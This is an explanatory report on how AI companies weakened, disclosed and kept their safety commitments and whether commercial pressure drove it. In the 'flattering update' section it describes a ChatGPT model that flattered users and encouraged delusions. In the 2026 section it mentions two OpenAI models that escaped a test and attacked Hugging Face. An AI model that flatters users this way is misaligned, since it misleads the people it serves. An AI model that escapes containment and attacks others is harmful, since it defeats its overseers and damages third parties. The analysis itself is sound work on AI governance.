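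The count also tends to look worse for companies that promised more, because they have more commitments to weaken or drop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contained 69 commitments, while DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework that they could weaken.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu tested whether companies' explanations allow a reader to find out what changed. For each material change, Zhu read only the company's own account, such as an announcement or a list of changes, and chose one of three labels:

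- *Announced*: a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- *Partially announced*: the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without describing the change.
- *Silent*: the account does not mention the change, even in general terms.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the account. It has a strict and a lenient form:

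Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 involved 86 material changes, including the new commitments. Zhu labeled 28 of them announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The strict rate counts both partially announced and silent changes, which gives 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, which gives 27 of 86, or 31%.

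Anthropic had explained the revision in more than 14,000 words, and the end of the promise to pause counts as announced. But it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now appeared only in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The first major revision of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, is arguably more troubling. Version 2.0 replaced the original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. This finding supports critics who say the company let people keep believing it had made a firmer promise than it had.

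Across the eight revisions that came with an account, companies made 392 material changes. A reader could not have identified 252 of them (64%) under the strict standard, or 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft. It was 57% for OpenAI, 67% for Meta, 71% for Naver and 75% for Google DeepMind's version 3.0.

These averages leave out the worst and the best disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. Counting all 88 of its material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71%. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit in five smaller revisions, so Zhu treated their rate as zero and traced only one, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a check. That revision weakened four commitments and added one, and the marked-up copy showed all five changes.

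The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company describes ten related changes in one general sentence, Zhu may count ten partially announced changes. Counting by section instead lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Under the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of the weakenings of their commitments and 52% of the strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to distinguish. Companies therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings less clearly. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The employees who write these accounts may be most interested in the new measures they have introduced.

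Some edits come without a new version number. Meta's February 2025 framework covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones. By late March, Meta had replaced it with a file that was still labeled version 1.1 but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

Zhu's numbers call for some caution because Zhu was the only person who coded the changes and also designed the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Claude models then repeated the coding to test its reliability, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where their codes differed from the earlier ones.

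The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, so the 75% figure is fairly stable. They agreed less on whether a company had announced a change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final labels, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is less secure than the strict rate, because the review of disputed entries reduced it from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

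Using Claude to judge Anthropic and its competitors is a conflict of interest. The results do not suggest that it favored Anthropic, since Claude classed 93% of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's version 3.0 as weakenings, close to OpenAI's 94%. An independent human coder would be a better safeguard, and Zhu has published the data so that others can repeat the work.

There are also too few revisions to judge whether SB 53 has made companies more open. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Zhu proposes a more demanding rule that would require companies to list every material change and its direction.

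### How strong the frameworks are

A weakened framework may still be better than one that was always weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of the twelve frameworks. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may consider".

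Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median for the twelve companies was 18%. The scores are low, but the standard was deliberately high, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. Because at least one company had already made each of these promises, it is hard to argue that they are all impractical. However, a small developer can make an ambitious promise more easily if its models are unlikely to become so dangerous that it would have to act on the promise.

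The frameworks were weakest where outsiders would most need precise commitments. Every company scored below 25% for defining, in terms others could check, how much risk it would accept. Nine of the twelve scored zero for promising to look for unknown kinds of risk. Most had no senior executive specifically responsible for risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

The scores are based on what companies wrote, so a company with good practices and a short document could score badly. They also measure whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process works. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2, so it does not account for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause.

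The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers much more than frameworks, including how models perform in safety tests, how companies protect whistleblowers and whether they work with the military. A panel of seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each panelist decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

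Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for existential risks, such as losing control of a very advanced system.

The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, because the grade reflects how good a framework is, not whether it has become worse.

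The institute's campaigning gives it an interest in the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several panelists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about the other four.

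These objections apply to the grades more than to the finding about pauses. A panel with different opinions might have given Anthropic a B or a D. But anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, and Zhu's work independently confirms that Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause and that Meta softened its rule against release.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The first comprehensive study of compliance examined the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House beginning in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

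The average score was 53%, based on evidence available by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this, but their detailed scores average 23% because those scores include full marks for the software company Palantir.

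A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of their actions, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate sound or images passed automatically.

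| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The studies rank the companies in a similar order. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta, and xAI is last in every study that includes it. Anthropic's 80% measures how many modest promises it could document, while its 34% measures how close its framework came to a very demanding standard, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline over time.

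The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, follows individual cases instead of giving scores. Its Watchtower website records edits to AI companies' policies and apparent violations of them. The project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its website, apparently without announcing it, as OODA Loop reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The deletion made the commitments harder to find, but it does not prove that Anthropic stopped keeping them.

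Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the project's cases. The clearest is that of xAI, which in August 2025 set a rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. If the rule did apply, xAI breached its commitment and later removed the limit that had made the breach visible.

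OpenAI's case is more disputed. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project believes this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might seem to fall short, but said the requirement was ambiguously worded and applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It had no reliable way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

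That same month Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had run more. A week later it published a safety report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Gallagher suspects the new Deep Think was already using. This is stronger evidence that Google disclosed its tests late than that it failed to run them.

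Cases like these are more direct evidence of what companies do than scores are. They cannot show how often companies break their commitments, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody has counted the times companies kept their commitments. The Midas Project may also interpret a rule more strictly than the company does.

A company can also comply more easily by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed the framework and still tell the public little about safety.

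### What changes in wording cannot show

Counting changes to the text of companies' safety frameworks can make their conduct look worse or better than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which such a count would record as a weakening, although the company did pause in November by holding back new models. xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests but, as Stelling and colleagues note, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on them. That promise would still count as intact until xAI edited the text.

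Wording still matters because a firm promise gives employees, customers and courts something to hold a company to, which is most useful when the company would prefer to do something else. But the risk to the public also depends on how capable the models are, whether the safeguards work and how hard people try to get around them. None of the studies tracked these factors over time alongside the changes in wording.

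None of them tested why commitments weakened. They did not compare the changes with companies' revenue, funding or competition, so they cannot separate commercial pressure from other causes. Most of Zhu's twelve revisions took place between early 2025 and mid-2026, when models improved rapidly, new laws took effect and the US government became less interested in regulating AI. Because these developments overlapped, even a perfect count of the changes would not show what caused them.

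## Whether commercial pressure causes the weakening

Commercial pressure could weaken a company's safety commitments by at least four routes, and each would leave different evidence:

- **Competition between developers.** A company relaxes a safeguard because a rival would otherwise overtake it. Its policies or its executives would mention rivals, and changes would follow rivals' moves.
- **Dependence on outside capital.** A company avoids promises that might frighten investors. Companies that live on investors' money would weaken their commitments more than companies that pay for AI out of profits.
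- **Revenue and user-growth targets.** Managers cut a test short or release a doubtful product to meet a date or a number. Schedules and internal messages would show this.
- **Employees' shareholdings.** Staff who would lose money if the company slowed down keep quiet about problems, or side with the executives who want to go faster.

### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical account of competition between developers is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has five variables:

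- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is low, a team can gain a lot by being careless.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

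The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

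s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 more than a loss, so the team would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.005, because it already had a 50% chance of winning, and a win would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change. Yet both would do better if both were fully careful, because each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

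The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everybody knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. Frontier developers publish test scores with almost every new model, so they know fairly well who is close behind.

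The model leaves out much of the real market. It has one race and one winner, whereas in 2026 OpenAI came second to Anthropic in revenue and was still selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. Teams choose their level of safety once and never react to an accident. They face no lawsuits, regulators or customers, and no precaution makes a product better. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged some of the simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity.

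The model does not include money either. Teams cut corners because they do not want to lose, whether they are after profit, prestige or a chance to make the technology safe themselves. Two nonprofits that distrusted each other would behave the same way. Evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments therefore does not necessarily show that commercial pressure weakens them.

Later models produce some different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down. Secrecy can therefore increase the danger, whereas in the 2013 model it reduces it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It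 argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

Experiments offer a little support for the idea that people copy a careless rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people playing a two-player race. In each round a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate reward. Unsafe moves increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they were more likely to move unsafely if their opponent had just done so.

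The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were behind took more risks, but the result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han also had not planned these analyses, and looked for such patterns after their original hypotheses failed.

### What the companies say about rivals and investors

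The best evidence that competition weakened safety commitments comes from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher considers a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, even more revealing. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Still, he was an insider describing how pressure to avoid a slowdown could distort a safety assessment, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

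Kaplan and Karnofsky argued that a pause by one company would do little for safety if others continued, not that Anthropic needed the revenue. Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a company must sell its models to pay for the next ones, but they lead to different predictions. If Anthropic cared only about safety, it should welcome a law that slows everyone equally, even if the law reduces its profits. Amodei's proposal in November for legal limits on the pace of development is some evidence of a safety motive, though a company in the lead would also lose less from such limits.

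In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies that pay for them would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Anthropic dropped its promise 19 months later. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterward, but someone who expected the promise to fail for technical reasons would have predicted the same outcome.

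Zhu's counts of changes between versions of the frameworks allow a rough test. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on outside capital. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 73% of its commitments in its 2025 revision, and Anthropic 81% in version 3.0. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could draw on profits from other businesses. Google DeepMind's figures were 52% in one revision and 15% in the next, and the figure for Meta and Microsoft was about 22%.

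The pattern is what the critics would expect, but Naver, a profitable South Korean internet company, weakened, removed or moved 65% of its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised more to begin with, and there are too few companies to tell whether that or commercial pressure explains the pattern.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the incentives that the two companies faced in September 2026. They were preparing to go public at enormous valuations and had to keep releasing better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, on which the developers would have to earn a return. These figures make the pressure plausible, but they don't show that a company gave up a particular safeguard because an investor objected.

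### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, depends on scarce and expensive chips.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people who said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for extra chips. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

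Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended the thread by urging the remaining employees to act with the seriousness their work required.

The promise was vaguer than the headline figure suggests. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get the computing power evenly over four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on superintelligence alignment, not only for this team, and expected other teams to contribute. It could have argued that their work counted towards the promise, or that most of the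 computing power would come later. But it did not answer Kahn's questions, and closing the team made it less likely that OpenAI would make up the shortfall later.

The evidence that OpenAI failed to provide the computing power is fairly good, because several people with direct knowledge agreed and Leike said much the same under his own name. There is less evidence about why. Leike blamed the company's focus on products, but OpenAI has never published a record of what it used the chips for instead.

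Office politics may explain part of the team's chip shortage. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, before the dispute. An early shortage would fit commercial pressure better than office politics, but it would also fit ordinary competition between research teams.

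Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work, and emphasized testing actual models over theorizing about future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this might be sensible but that critics had good reason to be skeptical. The move could put safety specialists closer to the models that mattered, but it also meant that nobody had a separate safety budget to defend.

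### The rush to release GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's main safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

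The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's conference. According to its unnamed sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated its persuasion risk on the border between low and medium, and the company's framework allowed it to release medium-risk models. The rushed tests therefore did not lead OpenAI to release a model its own rules prohibited.

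This case is better evidence of commercial pressure than the loss of Superalignment's computing power, because the sources describe a deadline, a rival and a shortened test. Nobody had to change the framework's wording, which suggests that commercial pressure may affect how carefully companies follow their commitments more than how they write them.

The Financial Times found a similar trend the following April. Testers said that OpenAI now gave them days to examine a new model, whereas some had been given months for GPT-4, and they blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations may be right, and the length of a test alone does not show how good it was.

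### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged some people's delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that please them. The ratings weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The model's behavior felt slightly wrong to some expert testers, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch.

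In November 2025 The New York Times reported that, in the trials, users of the flattering version were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for the model's behavior had found it too flattering, but the company gave more weight to the usage figures.

The newspaper also described a message from that October, in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The reporters learned of the message from four employees who had access to it.

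The October memo came after OpenAI's April decision and so cannot explain it, but it does show that managers discussed a safer product and a growth target together. The strongest evidence about the April decision is OpenAI's own account, in which the company admitted that favorable reactions from users outweighed its testers' doubts. OpenAI did not say that it wanted to increase revenue, but a company that measures success by how often people return will tend to favor a flattering model even if nobody intends to.

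### Internal papers and former employees

Much of the remaining evidence about OpenAI comes from people who left. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Tech Brew wrote that the investigation built a case that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its original mission of putting safety first as it grew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

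Notes written at the time are usually more reliable than memories years later, but both men had fallen out with Altman, and by 2026 both ran competing companies. Semafor describes the papers as mainly about whether Altman told the truth. He could have misled colleagues about safety because of money, ambition or a dislike of conflict, so dishonesty alone would not show which of these was the cause.

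There is less evidence of this kind about other companies. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. OpenAI features prominently in the evidence, perhaps partly because many of its employees have quarreled with it in public.

### Shares and silence

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have become rich from their shares, at least on paper. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its employees were expecting to sell some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. Nearly all of them threatened to leave unless he returned. The planned sale gave them a financial reason to support him, but many may simply have thought the board was wrong.

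The link between employees' shares and their silence is better documented. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it and was removing it.

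An employee's silence makes it less risky for a company to breach a safety commitment, because fewer outsiders hear of the breach, even though the commitment itself doesn't change. Silence also leaves the public evidence incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, at the risk of losing shares worth most of his family's wealth. Others in his position presumably signed.

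In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that his resignation drew wide attention to AI safety. In *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026), researchers said that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. This is informed testimony about the pace of development, but it does not identify a commitment that the companies changed for money.

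Amodei and Altman themselves called for a slowdown that month, while Anthropic went ahead with its plans to go public, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

### Other explanations and their timing

Commitments may have weakened for reasons that have little to do with money. Companies may have found their thresholds unworkable, as Anthropic said of its own, or learned that a safeguard was unnecessary. A government may have demanded a change, or the political climate may have made caution less valuable, especially after President Trump took office in January 2025. The changes should occur at different times under each explanation.

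| Explanation | Expected timing | Dates that fit | Dates that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Around launches and funding rounds | OpenAI revised its framework the day before releasing its o3 model (April 2025); Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 12 days after announcing a $30 billion funding round (February 2026) | Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened (April 2026) |
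| Unworkable thresholds | When a model comes close to a threshold | Anthropic dropped the promise two weeks after struggling to judge Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic added its competitor clause seven months before it first needed ASL-3 safeguards (October 2024) |
| New knowledge | After new findings, with changes in both directions | Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after a year of experience (October 2024) | The competitor clauses, which depend on rivals' conduct |
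| Government demands | After a demand, at the company that received it | Anthropic dropped the promise during its dispute with the Pentagon | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's actual demand |
| Political climate | At several American companies after January 2025 | Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons (February 2025); OpenAI added a competitor clause (April 2025) | OpenAI ended its ban on military use (January 2024); Anthropic added its competitor clause (October 2024) |

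The change of government cannot have started the weakening, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already loosened important commitments in 2024, but it may have encouraged further weakening. New knowledge explains some small revisions well. If it were the main cause, though, companies should have strengthened their commitments about as often as they weakened them, unless they had consistently promised too much at first. They may have, since they wrote their first frameworks before anyone had tried to follow one.

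The timing of changes to safety commitments is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it seems, because frontier developers release models and raise money so often that almost any change will fall near one of these events. If a company has a launch or a funding round every four weeks, no day is more than two weeks away from one. A convincing test would compare the dates of the changes with all the dates on which a company could have made them, and no one has published such a comparison.

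Technical difficulty and competition also overlap as explanations. A threshold is hardest to apply when crossing it would require an expensive pause, and a pause is expensive largely because rivals will not stop. Anthropic had promised to pause, and without competition it could have responded to an inconclusive test by waiting.

### Decisions that cost money

Three times in 2026, an AI company gave up money to keep a safety commitment, so commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome.

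Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not give up its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can stop military contractors from using a supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

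Anthropic sued and told the court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A judge temporarily blocked the measure in March. A federal judge ruled it unlawful in August, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause three days before Trump's order, so within a week it gave up one commitment and defended another at considerable risk. This may be because the limits on military use threatened its income from particular customers, whereas a pause would have threatened its place among the leading developers. If so, competing with rivals mattered more to Anthropic than immediate revenue. But the commitments also differed in practice, since Anthropic could keep the military limits simply by refusing, while the promise to pause depended on tests that it found hard to interpret.

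By August 2026, two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed its work on Astra.

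Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for successful behavior. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but other research and smaller training runs continued.

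OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing power. That is small for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, so the delay probably mattered more. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety.

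OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks at a commercially bad time. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) cited reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. It was falling behind Anthropic and was about to ask investors for $30 billion. If falling behind makes developers careless, OpenAI should have been reluctant to slow down.

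Some commenters whom Liu quotes had a less flattering interpretation. They suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not rule this out. OpenAI also had a strong self-interest in acting after its models had attacked another company, because another escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws and a loss of customers. The government does not seem to have directly ordered OpenAI to act, since a White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The delay to Astra was also short, as OpenAI introduced the model in September.

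The August pause also shows that a written commitment can work. OpenAI kept the requirement for "Critical" models when it loosened other parts of its framework in 2025, and it acted on that requirement even though it was unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. The company had sold its shares to the public 11 days earlier. The timing is consistent with the idea that dependence on capital had held Anthropic back, and that it was freer to slow down once it had the money. Yet the delay was a risk for a newly listed company. By November 28, its market value had already fallen from $1.76 trillion toward $1 trillion, according to Nolan.

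A delay can be a real sacrifice for one company without making the public much safer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime. One company's delay may make almost no difference to the industry's pace, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

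### The race to the top

Anthropic answers its critics by arguing that commercial pressure can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals have to compete on safety. This works only if buyers reward safety and competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices.

Competitors copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework. OpenAI published its first version three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments also helped, through the summit in Seoul and later through California's law, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments, as their similar competitor clauses suggest.

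Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and overtook OpenAI in revenue in the same year. This is the most obvious evidence that buyers reward safety, but businesses buy Claude largely for programming and office work, and they may have chosen it because it did that work well. No published study separates these two reasons for buying it.

The Pentagon dispute was closer to an experiment, because public attention to the companies' principles changed suddenly while their products stayed the same. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. TechCrunch reported that the number of people in the United States deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. Many consumers evidently cared about how the companies behaved. But some may have been reacting more to Trump or surveillance than to AI safety, and free downloads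 bring in little money.

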